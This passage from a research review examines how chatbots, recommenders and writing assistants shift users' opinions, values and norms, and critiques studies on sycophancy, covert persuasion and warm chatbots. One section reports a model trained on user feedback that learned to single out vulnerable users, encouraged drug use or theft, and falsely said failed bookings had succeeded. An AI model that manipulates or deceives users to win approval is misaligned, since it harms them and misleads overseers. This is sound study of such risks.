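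This result concerns questions with a true answer. The researchers also ran a simulation to see what happens to opinions that mix facts with values. In it, 100 copies of the language model GPT-4.1-Nano played members of the public, and another copy played an authority that read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One was whether people would remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure by her own ideals because she didn't retire when she was ill. Another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

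On all four topics, the agents converged on an extreme position, near either 0.1 or 0.9. The researchers report the same pattern across eight runs with different topics or starting opinions. In the Ginsburg simulation, opinions began in two groups with an average near 0.5, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9.

The feedback loop can explain why the agents came to agree, but it doesn't fully explain which opinion they settled on. If the authority had simply averaged the opinions, the group would have settled near 0.5. It moved to one side instead, perhaps because of how the language model summarises a debate or the attitudes it learned in training. The agents were also copies of one model, with instructions about how much to trust the authority, and they received no new evidence. People, by contrast, would argue with relatives, read the news and sometimes dislike being told what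 to think. Qiu and colleagues call the simulation simplified and want later versions to include new evidence. They also looked for a loss of diversity in real ChatGPT conversations, an analysis that belongs with the other studies of conversation records.

### Writing with the same assistant

A shared assistant could also change a social practice without changing anyone's opinions. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models how people's writing styles change when they use AI to draft and polish text. It defines a style by how often an author uses certain words, sentence structures and other features. In the model, each author has a preferred style but moves some way towards the assistant's. The paper compares three kinds of assistant.

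Suppose every author ends up halfway between their own preferred style and the assistant's. If they all share an assistant that never changes, the differences between them shrink by half. Retraining the shared assistant on what the authors write changes the style they converge on, but the differences still shrink by half. If each author has a personal assistant that learns two-thirds from that author and one-third from everyone, three-quarters of the original differences remain. If each assistant learns only from its own user, all of the differences remain.

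In the paper's simulations of 100 authors with varying degrees of conformity, the final diversity score rose from about 0.057 with no personalisation to 0.171 with full personalisation. A score of zero would mean that everyone wrote identically. These numbers come from invented authors with ten abstract features, so we can't use them to estimate how much real writing will converge.

This result and the DeepMind model together suggest that personalisation can preserve the differences between people while slowing change in each of them. A developer who measured only diversity would miss the slowdown.

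Thejaswi and colleagues also ask why authors would conform. A familiar style is easier to read, and reviewers may reward it. But an author who adopts it makes everyone else's writing a little less distinctive, because there is one fewer style to contrast with. If each author cares three times as much about the rewards of a standard style as about staying true to themselves or about standing out, each will give up two-thirds of their personal style, although the group would be better off if they gave up half. When the rewards are smaller, authors may still conform somewhat even though the group would be best off if nobody did.

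This conclusion depends on how much people value distinctiveness. If they don't care about it, which may be the case for a safety manual, convergence is useful standardisation. The model also leaves out what people read, whom they work with and what their profession expects. It covers only style, and people who write in similar ways can still hold different views.

### Systems that gain by changing their users

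In these models nobody intends to change people's values. A different worry is that training could reward an AI system for changing them. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) gives the example of a news website whose software tries to predict what readers will click. The software can succeed by learning what readers like, or by making their tastes more predictable. Its designers want the former, but both improve its score. The same problem can arise when people rate an AI system's answers, because the system can get better ratings by making the raters easier to satisfy.

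Designers often try to prevent this by training a system to maximize only its immediate reward, so that it has no incentive to change people now for later reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this defence with a simple game. Cooperating loses a program half a point now but gains it a whole point in the next round. A program that maximizes only immediate reward should never cooperate, and ordinary training almost always produced programs that didn't cooperate. The researchers then kept the reward the same but trained many programs side by side, repeatedly replacing the worst with copies of the best. Cooperation now often appeared, because programs that happened to cooperate had higher scores when the copies were made.

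The researchers found a similar effect in a simulated news service. Readers became more interested in the topics it showed them, and those who disliked its choices visited less often. Selecting the best of several recommenders made predictions more accurate, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The simulation guaranteed some change, so the finding is only that this training method increased it. The researchers also tried moving each program between separate environments so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier actions. This largely worked in the simple tests but failed in the news service.

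Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured how much a recommender could gain by changing users' tastes. Their simulated users became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when they developed certain tastes. A recommender that planned ahead increased engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. It scored 7.49 for engagement, compared with 5.71 for one that considered only the next choice. Judged by the users' original tastes, the same recommendations scored −0.08 and 1.99 respectively.

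The researchers then penalised recommendations that users would have liked less under their original tastes, or under the tastes they would have developed from a random selection. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the score by original tastes rose to 6.21. A developer could estimate such shifts before release by training a model of users on records of their past choices. When Carroll and colleagues tried this on their simulated users, the estimates were sometimes very inaccurate but still ranked the recommenders correctly. Because they had designed the experiment so that manipulation would increase engagement, it doesn't show how often this would happen on a real platform.

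A penalty of this kind needs a standard for deciding which tastes count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows why that standard is hard to choose. In its example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if he became a believer. The first one he sees counts as −100 by his present preferences, and each further one counts as +100 once he believes. A system that adds up his satisfaction, judged at each step by the preferences he has then, will therefore convert him whenever it has more than two steps.

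Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences prevents this if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories forever, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. A developer who tries to avoid changing people's preferences can therefore end up keeping those preferences from changing at all. Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible standards and found that each either permitted influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. We can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is acceptable, because the same numbers could describe Bob hating exercise until somebody persuaded him to take it up.

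Micah Carroll and Anca Dragan, who worked on both of these studies, have since tested the incentive in chatbots. Companies are drawn to user feedback because, unlike paid ratings, it is free. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), they trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to win approval from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all the situations they tried. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or steal, and told users that failed bookings had succeeded.

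In the therapy conversations, the researchers also varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training reduced the harm only slightly. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

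The vulnerable users were easy to spot because the researchers had asked a language model to write descriptions that made them seem gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and made the others seem independent. Real users give less consistent clues. The experiment still shows that a developer can't rely on average results, because a test with 50 typical users could easily include nobody the model would treat badly.

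More recent work has moved from preventing single acts of manipulation to studying how preferences develop over time. Tomašev and colleagues present their population model as an extension of Carroll and others' work on individual users. They also build on a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran that developers should manage how AI affects a person's preferences over the long run. None of these studies has measured how much a deployed chatbot shifts its users' values to gain their approval.

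### How simulated users work

The experiment by Williams and colleagues would have been unethical with real people in distress, which is one reason to use simulated users. A researcher gives a language model a description of a person and a situation, for example a 34-year-old nurse who dislikes conflict and whose brother wants a second loan. That model writes the nurse's messages, and the chatbot under test replies. Another model may rate the replies as the nurse would, or judge whether her views have changed. By varying the description, the researcher can produce thousands of conversations in a day.

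The details of the simulation affect how realistic the results are. Williams and colleagues had a language model write thousands of opening situations for each type of conversation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote any later user messages and gave most of the users' feedback. When users asked for advice on risky behaviour, GPT-4o-mini gave the feedback instead, because Llama's ratings weren't realistic enough. The researchers still considered this set-up unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience at first.

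A review by Mitchell and colleagues reports that researchers have also used simulated users to study what happens when a sycophantic chatbot talks to someone with delusions or other mental health problems. Simulated users are attractive for testing before release, when a developer has no real users to observe. But the review also describes several weaknesses of the method, which matter most when studying slow changes in values.

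Simulated people become less realistic as conversations get longer. Each message depends on the earlier ones, so a small oddity can grow until a simulated nurse no longer resembles a real person. Instructing the model to stick closely to her description makes her too static, because a real nurse might change jobs or make up with her brother. Most simulations cover only a few sessions. Language models are also poor at judging how much time has passed, so they may treat ten mentions of despair in one evening much the same as ten spread over ten weeks, though the second pattern may be more worrying.

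Stereotyping arises because a few lines of description leave out nearly everything about a person. The model fills the gaps with whatever its training data associates with the person's age, job or nationality. If the data suggests that older people distrust technology, simulated pensioners will resist a chatbot's influence, and the developer may wrongly conclude that real pensioners are safe from it. The simulated population may also be less varied than the real one, which is a serious flaw in a study of whether AI makes people more alike.

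Unfamiliar harms are the hardest to find with simulated users, because a language model can only produce reactions that it has learned from text or can piece together from it. A model trained on writing from before companion chatbots would probably not have shown how upset some people become when a company withdraws one. A simulation also leaves out the people around the user, such as an old friend who notices that a nurse has stopped calling, unless a researcher thinks to add them.

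Developers can partly check the accuracy of simulated users by comparing their conversations with real ones from an earlier product. If simulated users give in to bad advice twice as often as real users did, the developer at least knows which way the simulation errs. Developers can't make this comparison for a harm that hasn't happened yet, so a simulation that shows no sign of the harm is weak evidence that it won't occur. A simulation that does show harm is more useful, because the developer can take the conversation that went wrong and test a milder form of the same chatbot behaviour with volunteers.

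## Experiments on a single conversation

Researchers can test a chatbot's effect on people in less than an hour by asking volunteers what they think or care about, letting some of them talk to the chatbot, and asking again. Most of these experiments measure opinions about one issue or one person's conduct. Values are harder to measure, because a value guides a decision only when it conflicts with other values.

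### The circle of values

Psychologists often measure values with a theory and questionnaire developed by Shalom Schwartz. His current theory arranges nineteen values in a circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, so people who care about achievement tend to care about power too. Values on opposite sides conflict, as power does with concern for the welfare of strangers.

The circle has four parts. Openness to change (independence, novelty and pleasure) and self-enhancement (achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (security, tradition and conformity) and self-transcendence (care for friends and family, other people and nature) make up social focus.

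Schwartz's revised Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-RR) contains 57 short descriptions of people, three for each value. One might describe somebody who thinks it is important to be ambitious. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me).

Some people give high ratings to everything. Someone who answers 5 throughout has the same priorities as someone who answers 3 throughout, so researchers subtract each person's average rating from their score for each value. The resulting scores show only relative importance, so if someone starts to rate achievement higher and changes nothing else, their scores for all other values fall slightly.

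### Chatbots that recommended nothing

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) used this questionnaire to test whether a chatbot can change people's priorities without giving any advice. They recruited 200 American adults and showed each of them three dilemmas from Reddit. In one, someone has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes where they live now. In another, a 23-year-old who does most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability has signed a lease two hours away. After each dilemma, participants wrote at least 30 words of advice and answered a different third of the questionnaire.

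AI was involved only in the second dilemma. Fifty people discussed it with ChatGPT, fifty with Claude and fifty with Gemini, for up to ten minutes. The researchers told each chatbot to be a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without recommending anything or promoting any value. Every conversation began with the same question about what was worth weighing, so that nobody revealed a preference in their first message. The other fifty, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words. The researchers had made it from the three models' answers, and it only restated considerations already in the dilemma.

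The main measure was each person's average rating of the seven personal descriptions minus their average rating of the ten social ones. It left out two of the nineteen values, which fall between the personal and social categories. Before the conversation, all four groups leaned slightly towards social focus, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. Afterwards, ChatGPT users had moved towards personal focus by 0.43 points more than the control group, Claude users by 0.38 and Gemini users by 0.31 (effect sizes of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37).

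Nearly all of this shift came from self-enhancement, as the chatbot users gave more weight to success and influence. Their self-transcendence, or concern for others, fell in relative terms, but their actual ratings of it hardly changed.

By the next dilemma, which nobody discussed with a chatbot, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared, ranging from −0.06 to +0.08. About a third of the gap closed because the control group had moved towards personal focus, and the rest because the chatbot users moved back. With fifty people per group, each of these estimates could be about a quarter of a point too high or too low, so a small effect may have remained.

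It isn't clear why three different chatbots had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues point to earlier findings that commercial models tend to express the values of rich Western countries, which favour autonomy and achievement, but their experiment doesn't test that explanation. The chatbot users also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than the control group and had to type messages about it. Thinking harder about a stranger's career might make success seem more important even without a chatbot.

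Participants' advice contained more words and ideas from their own conversation than from someone else's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. But the chatbot users' advice didn't become more alike. The researchers didn't score whether the advice favored taking the job, so we don't know whether the shift led more people to recommend it.

The main measure would also miss some changes. In the earlier example of the woman whose brother wants a loan, a chatbot that dwelt on her savings might lead her to put security above loyalty. The measure counts both as social focus, so her score could stay the same.

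### A chatbot instructed to change moral judgements

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied a chatbot that tried to shift people's moral judgments in a particular direction. Fifty-three people, recruited through the University of Hong Kong, read eight short scenes, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. For each scene, they gave a rating from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. In four of the conversations, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating without admitting it. In the other four, it made small talk, such as asking whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the scenes once more.

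The chatbot argued for leniency if someone's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Only 26 of the 47 people had given any rating low enough for the chatbot to try to raise.

| Conversation | First rating | Just afterwards | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
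| Small talk (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The paper reports its largest effect at follow-up, for strictness, as *d* = 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the results section. Neither figure fits the ratings well. The average rose by 1.48 points, and the spread of scores was 0.9 at the start and 2.0 at follow-up, so *d* should be between about 0.7 and 1.7, depending on the spread used. The abstract also says that the effects grew stronger over the two weeks, but the changes between the second and third ratings were too small to distinguish from chance.

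A bigger problem with the two-week result is regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high ratings to be followed by lower ones and unusually low ratings by higher ones. Suppose a man would usually rate the manager's favouritism 6, but today he is annoyed with his own boss and rates it 8. In two weeks he will probably rate it nearer 6, even if nobody has tried to persuade him. Because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, persuasion and regression would look the same.

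Falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out in the small-talk average, so Teng and colleagues split the small-talk scenes into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below it. Ratings in neither group changed noticeably during the session, whereas ratings of the scenes people had discussed with the persuasive chatbot did. This is good evidence of an immediate effect.

Over the following two weeks, however, the high ratings in the small-talk condition also fell, which the researchers attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered barely changed, and the researchers take this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But this check compares only the second and third ratings. To measure how much persuasion remained, they would need to compare the total change since the first rating in both conditions. If the small-talk ratings had fallen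 just as far by the third rating, the chatbot would have made no lasting difference.

The small talk about pets is another weakness in the design, because it gives people no reason to think about the manager. Five minutes of discussion with a neutral partner might also have made extreme judgements more moderate. Choosing the chatbot's direction at random for every scene would have solved both problems, but the researchers did this only when the first rating was exactly 5.

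Ratings of how much punishment people deserved changed less consistently. Participants found the persuasive and small-talk chatbots equally likeable and convincing. The researchers conclude that people were unaware of the influence, but someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing for something and still like it. The experiment measured judgements of particular scenes, not values, despite the paper's title.

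### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people by agreeing with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by measuring how often this happens. They gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

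The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four such quarrels and read a reply that either defended or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other had instructions to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

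Afterwards, people rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising or changing their behaviour. In the imagined quarrels, those who read the sycophantic reply rated themselves 2.04 points more right in one experiment and 1.53 in the other, and were 28% and 21% less willing to repair the relationship. The differences were smaller for real quarrels, at 1.04 points and 10%, perhaps because people already knew much more about their own disputes than a chatbot could tell them. In letters to the other person, 75% of people in the critical condition apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic condition.

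Neither the tone of the reply (warm or mechanical) nor whether participants thought a human had written it made a detectable difference to these judgements. Participants rated sycophantic replies as better and said they were more likely to use the same adviser again. Training a model on users' ratings could therefore make the problem worse, as in the simulations of user feedback.

These experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues explain that when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as approval. The experiments therefore show how far apart the two kinds of advice left people, but not how far either kind moved them. The 10% difference could come mostly from the sycophantic chatbot making people stubborn or from the critical one making them contrite.

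More willingness to apologise isn't always an improvement, either. Forum users had judged the person to be at fault in the imagined quarrels, but nobody had judged the real ones, so the critical chatbot had to find fault with people who might have done nothing wrong. The experiments also measured intentions immediately after the advice, so they don't show who actually apologised. Later experiments have followed the effects of sycophancy for three weeks.

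### Suggestions while writing

An assistant can influence someone's opinion on an issue without discussing it with them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier experiment in which 1,506 Americans were asked to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others used an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made it favour one side. They could accept its suggestions with the tab key or ignore them.

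People who wrote posts with an AI assistant that favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good as the control group, who wrote alone. An assistant that was critical of social media had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect sizes for opinions were 0.22 and 0.19, much smaller than the effects on the posts themselves. Most people considered the suggestions balanced and reasonable. Even when the assistant disagreed with them, only 30% noticed that it was one-sided.

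Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the experiment what they had believed before it, because asking beforehand might have made people stick to the view they stated. The assistant had slightly shifted these answers as well, so they were an unreliable guide to earlier opinions.

A larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026), fixed this. In its second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for convicted criminals, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had a biased assistant shifted towards the assistant's position, while those of the control group didn't.

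The first experiment of the follow-up, with 1,485 people, tested whether the assistant changed opinions simply by giving people new information. Everyone wrote about standardised tests in schools, and one group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without its help. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, the assistant changed opinions more than the list did. It shifted them by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of its suggestions. The suggestions may work by interrupting people as they form a view and bringing particular arguments to mind, but the experiments weren't designed to identify the cause.

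In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) showed some of their 149 Indian and American participants a chart of values attributed to the AI, which reduced the share of the final essay that came from the AI by an average of 20%. They didn't test whether the chart protected anyone's opinions. Since people can be influenced by suggestions they reject, using less of an assistant's text might not help much.

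### Why the results differ

Teng and colleagues, whose chatbot had an agenda, found a change after two weeks, while the shift that Rahman and colleagues found with a neutral chatbot had largely gone by the next task. The agenda may not explain this difference, because the two experiments tested persistence differently. Teng and colleagues returned to the same eight scenes, so a participant who had decided that the manager meant well might simply have remembered that conclusion. Rahman and colleagues used a new dilemma each time. They might have found a lasting change in people's advice about the original dilemma if they had asked about it again, and Teng and colleagues might have found no change if they had used a new scene.

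A judgement about one case can also outlast a change in priorities because it is tied to something specific. Priorities depend more on what a person has just been thinking about, and they tend to return to normal once she thinks about something else, though not always quickly. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments in which psychologists deliberately changed people's reported priorities, usually by a small to medium amount. The effect of one 30-minute exercise was still detectable after four weeks. A chatbot instructed to promote a particular value might have a similarly lasting effect, but neither experiment tested that.

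The size of an effect also depends on the comparison group, so experiments can correctly find different effects for the same sycophantic advice. Suppose this advice makes people feel half a point more justified than no advice does, and critical advice makes them feel half a point less justified. An experiment that compares sycophantic advice with critical advice will find a difference of one point, and one that compares it with no advice will find half a point. An experiment that compares it with the same praise on a printed page may find almost no difference.

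By this standard, Rahman and colleagues used a demanding comparison, because their control group also read AI-written text about the dilemma. Their figures therefore exclude any effect of the text itself. A control conversation about pets excludes only the effect of talking to a chatbot at all, so we can't compare the two studies' effect sizes to determine which chatbot was more influential.

### What a single session cannot show

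People who use chatbots for advice often go back to them. The shift towards personal focus might build up over many conversations, stop occurring as people get used to the chatbot, or return in every conversation and fade afterwards. In the last case, a woman's answers to a values questionnaire between conversations would never change, but she would give her own success more weight in every decision she made with the chatbot. If millions of people decided in this way whether to move away from their families, a social practice could change while their lasting values stayed the same. To distinguish these possibilities, a longitudinal study would have to measure people both during and between conversations.

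Experimenters also decide who uses which chatbot and what they discuss. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes being criticised can switch to a more agreeable chatbot, or phone a friend who always takes her side. The average effect on volunteers who must finish the conversation may therefore differ from the effect on people who choose their own advisers.

Researchers also learn little about norms from a single session, because the other people involved are absent. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they intended to apologise, but didn't question the people they had quarrelled with. Some of those people might have apologised first, and others might have ended the friendship.

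## Experiments lasting several weeks

The effect of a single conversation with a chatbot may fade within days, but people who use one every day for a month have time to grow attached to it, get bored with it or stop asking anyone else for advice. Several research teams have followed people through repeated conversations to see which of these happens. They mostly measured attachment, loneliness and attitudes to AI. One team asked about norms, but none reports how people's value priorities changed.

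### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested how a chatbot's friendliness affects people over time in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They needed versions of one model that differed in friendliness by known amounts. Written instructions are a crude way to produce these versions, because "be fairly warm" has no fixed meaning and a user can undo it by asking the chatbot to act more like a tool.

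The researchers used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, which pass through a series of layers before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers add to these lists at a single layer. To find the vector, they had language models write thousands of conversations, each with two alternative replies. If a user mentions a bad day at work, for example, one reply might express sorrow and ask for the whole story, while the other lists ways to manage stress. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely.

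The researchers could then set the dose by adding a full copy of the vector (+1) or half a copy (+0.5), leaving the model alone (0), or subtracting half a copy (−0.5) or a full copy (−1). At the warm end, the chatbot joked, confided in users and claimed to have feelings; at the cold end, it was formal and impersonal. In a preliminary test with 297 people, ratings of its warmth rose linearly with the dose, and its replies stayed coherent. But the vector also made the model more sycophantic. Over a slightly wider range of doses, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% to 89%, so the trials can't separate the effects of warmth from those of sycophancy.

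In the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to one of the five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their own feelings, health and relationships, and half debated government policy. In a second trial, 1,506 other people from the same pool each had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

### Liking it less and missing it more

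The table compares people who had a warm version (+0.5 or +1) with people who had a cold one (−0.5 or −1) in the four-week trial. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| What people rated | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
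| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Whether it was more like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Whether AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. About half of this change came from people tiring of the warm versions, and half from people coming to like the cold ones.

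Sadness at the end of the week rose by about two points a week on average, and slightly faster with the warm versions, even though people felt less and less understood. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people go on wanting something they enjoy less. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good, so they may have been sad about losing it without having grown more attached each week.

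The researchers also classified participants by their individual trends. Over time, 23% liked the chatbot less but missed it more, while 45% both liked it and missed it more. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person fell into the first group. This classification uses only the direction of each person's trend, so it treats a tiny change the same as a large one.

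Attachment peaked at a dose of +0.5, as did engagement, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future. All four were lower at +1. Perhaps people are put off by a machine that claims to have had experiences, but the trial didn't test this. A dose-response curve, which relates the size of a dose to its effect, can reveal patterns that a comparison of two versions would miss. A developer who toned down a very warm chatbot from +1 to +0.5 could make its users more attached to it. The peak's exact position is uncertain because the researchers tested only five doses of one model. When they scored 100 other models on the same scale, the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, and newer models tended to be warmer.

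### Friends, minds and wellbeing

On average, people in every group still saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend. The warm versions shifted this view toward "friend" within the first week, after which it held steady. This may be an early sign of the change in the meaning of "friend" that philosophers anticipate. But the question didn't measure what people mean by "friend", so they may equally have been describing one chatbot without changing their idea of friendship.

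The answers about consciousness concerned AI in general. Most people still thought that AI isn't really conscious, but a month with a warm version made them less sure. A single session had no detectable effect on this belief a month later. If many people came to think that AI systems can suffer, their views on how to treat these systems could change too, although the trial didn't ask about that.

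Right after a conversation, people felt slightly more positive with a warm version than with a cold one, but this advantage shrank over the month. At the end of the trial, emotional health, a combined measure of mood, anxiety and depression, was the same with both versions, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations. Social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, differed by 0.04, which could be chance. A null result this precise is informative, but it compares one chatbot with another, and people might have done better or worse without any.

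The second trial offers a rough comparison. People who had debated policy for a month had slightly better emotional health than those who had done a single session, while people who had discussed their feelings were no better off. The researchers suggest that a month of emotional conversations with AI may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. This evidence is weak because they didn't assign people to the two trials at random, and because the margin of error they report for the policy result doesn't fit the estimate.

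### Three weeks of agreement

After one conversation, sycophantic advice can make people more confident that they are right. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) examines how it affects people's relationships over three weeks. The study randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot.

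The chatbot users had twelve conversations about topics of their choice from a list of sixteen, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be about to do something unwise, because agreement is most likely to matter there. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o, which agrees with people so readily that the researchers had to run the neutral version's answers through it a second time to remove the validation.

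Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their chatbot and to close friends or family. They still leaned towards people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic chatbot than among users of the neutral one, an effect size of 0.19. In a random pair with one person from each group, the user of the sycophantic chatbot would be more drawn to AI about 55 times in 100. The difference appeared early and stayed roughly the same, but the feeling of being understood by the chatbot increased over the weeks, even though the chatbot remembered nothing from one conversation to the next.

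Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they reported spending as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. People in the neutral group felt better understood by others than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. This advantage was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group, and those who felt the smallest advantage tended to be the least satisfied.

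That explanation is plausible, but the researchers couldn't assign anyone to feel understood. The advice itself may have contributed, because the sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-centred than the others'. Someone who acts on self-centred advice may have a worse time with friends. People may also have come away blaming the other person in the quarrel, but a separate experiment with 1,099 people found no such effect after one conversation.

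We don't know whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral one raised it. The group without a chatbot can't be used for comparison, because it took only the first and last surveys, and the questions about advice and satisfaction were in the weekly ones. Before and after the study, all four groups answered questions about feeling understood by other people, intellectual humility and rating oneself above average. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ clearly on these measures.

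### What people consider acceptable

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring norms, although it lasted only five days. Its 992 participants talked with a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, including how to set boundaries and plan a difficult conversation. One version of the chatbot had no information about the participants, one had access to their earlier conversations, and one had a summary of a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

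Before and after the five days, participants rated how comfortable they were with four statements about what is acceptable for people to do. Approval rose for all four:

| It is acceptable for people to... | Average rise, all groups | Differences between groups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| seek advice from AI | 0.17 | Memory group 0.22 lower and survey group 0.15 lower than the group with no personalisation |
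| seek emotional support and care from AI | 0.45 | Memory group 0.18 lower |
| have friendships with AI | 0.47 | None detected |
| share intimate information with AI | 0.74 | None detected |

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the differences between groups can be attributed to personalisation. Assuming the groups started at the same level, approval of seeking advice rose by about 0.29 points with the ordinary chatbot, 0.14 with the survey-based one and 0.07 with the one that remembered. Personalisation therefore slowed the increase. But the researchers made eight such comparisons, and only the 0.22-point difference between the ordinary chatbot and the one that remembered would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

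The average rises are larger, but their cause is less certain, because everyone in the study used a chatbot. Five days of conversation may well have made participants more tolerant, but they may also have guessed what the researchers were interested in, or answered differently the second time. Approval rose most for sharing intimate information, which participants had just been paid to do, and people often come to approve of what they have already done. A comparison group that wrote about their relationships in a diary for the same five days would have helped separate these explanations.

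Akbulut and colleagues also report that people in two of the three groups became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. But their figures compare comfort with people and comfort with the chatbot after the study, and that gap can widen because comfort with the chatbot rose. The question also asked about chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini at the start, but at the end it asked about the chatbot the participant had been talking to all week.

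In the entry survey, participants rated ten of Schwartz's values, including power and tradition. The researchers used these answers to describe participants to the survey-based chatbot and didn't ask the questions again. Repeating them on the fifth day would have directly measured whether any participant's priorities had changed.

### More of the chatbot, or less

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice. The 981 people who finished answered questions about loneliness, contact with others, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

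The first version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* reported several differences between these conditions, such as less loneliness with a voice than with text. The revised version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions, but it does report that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were assigned.

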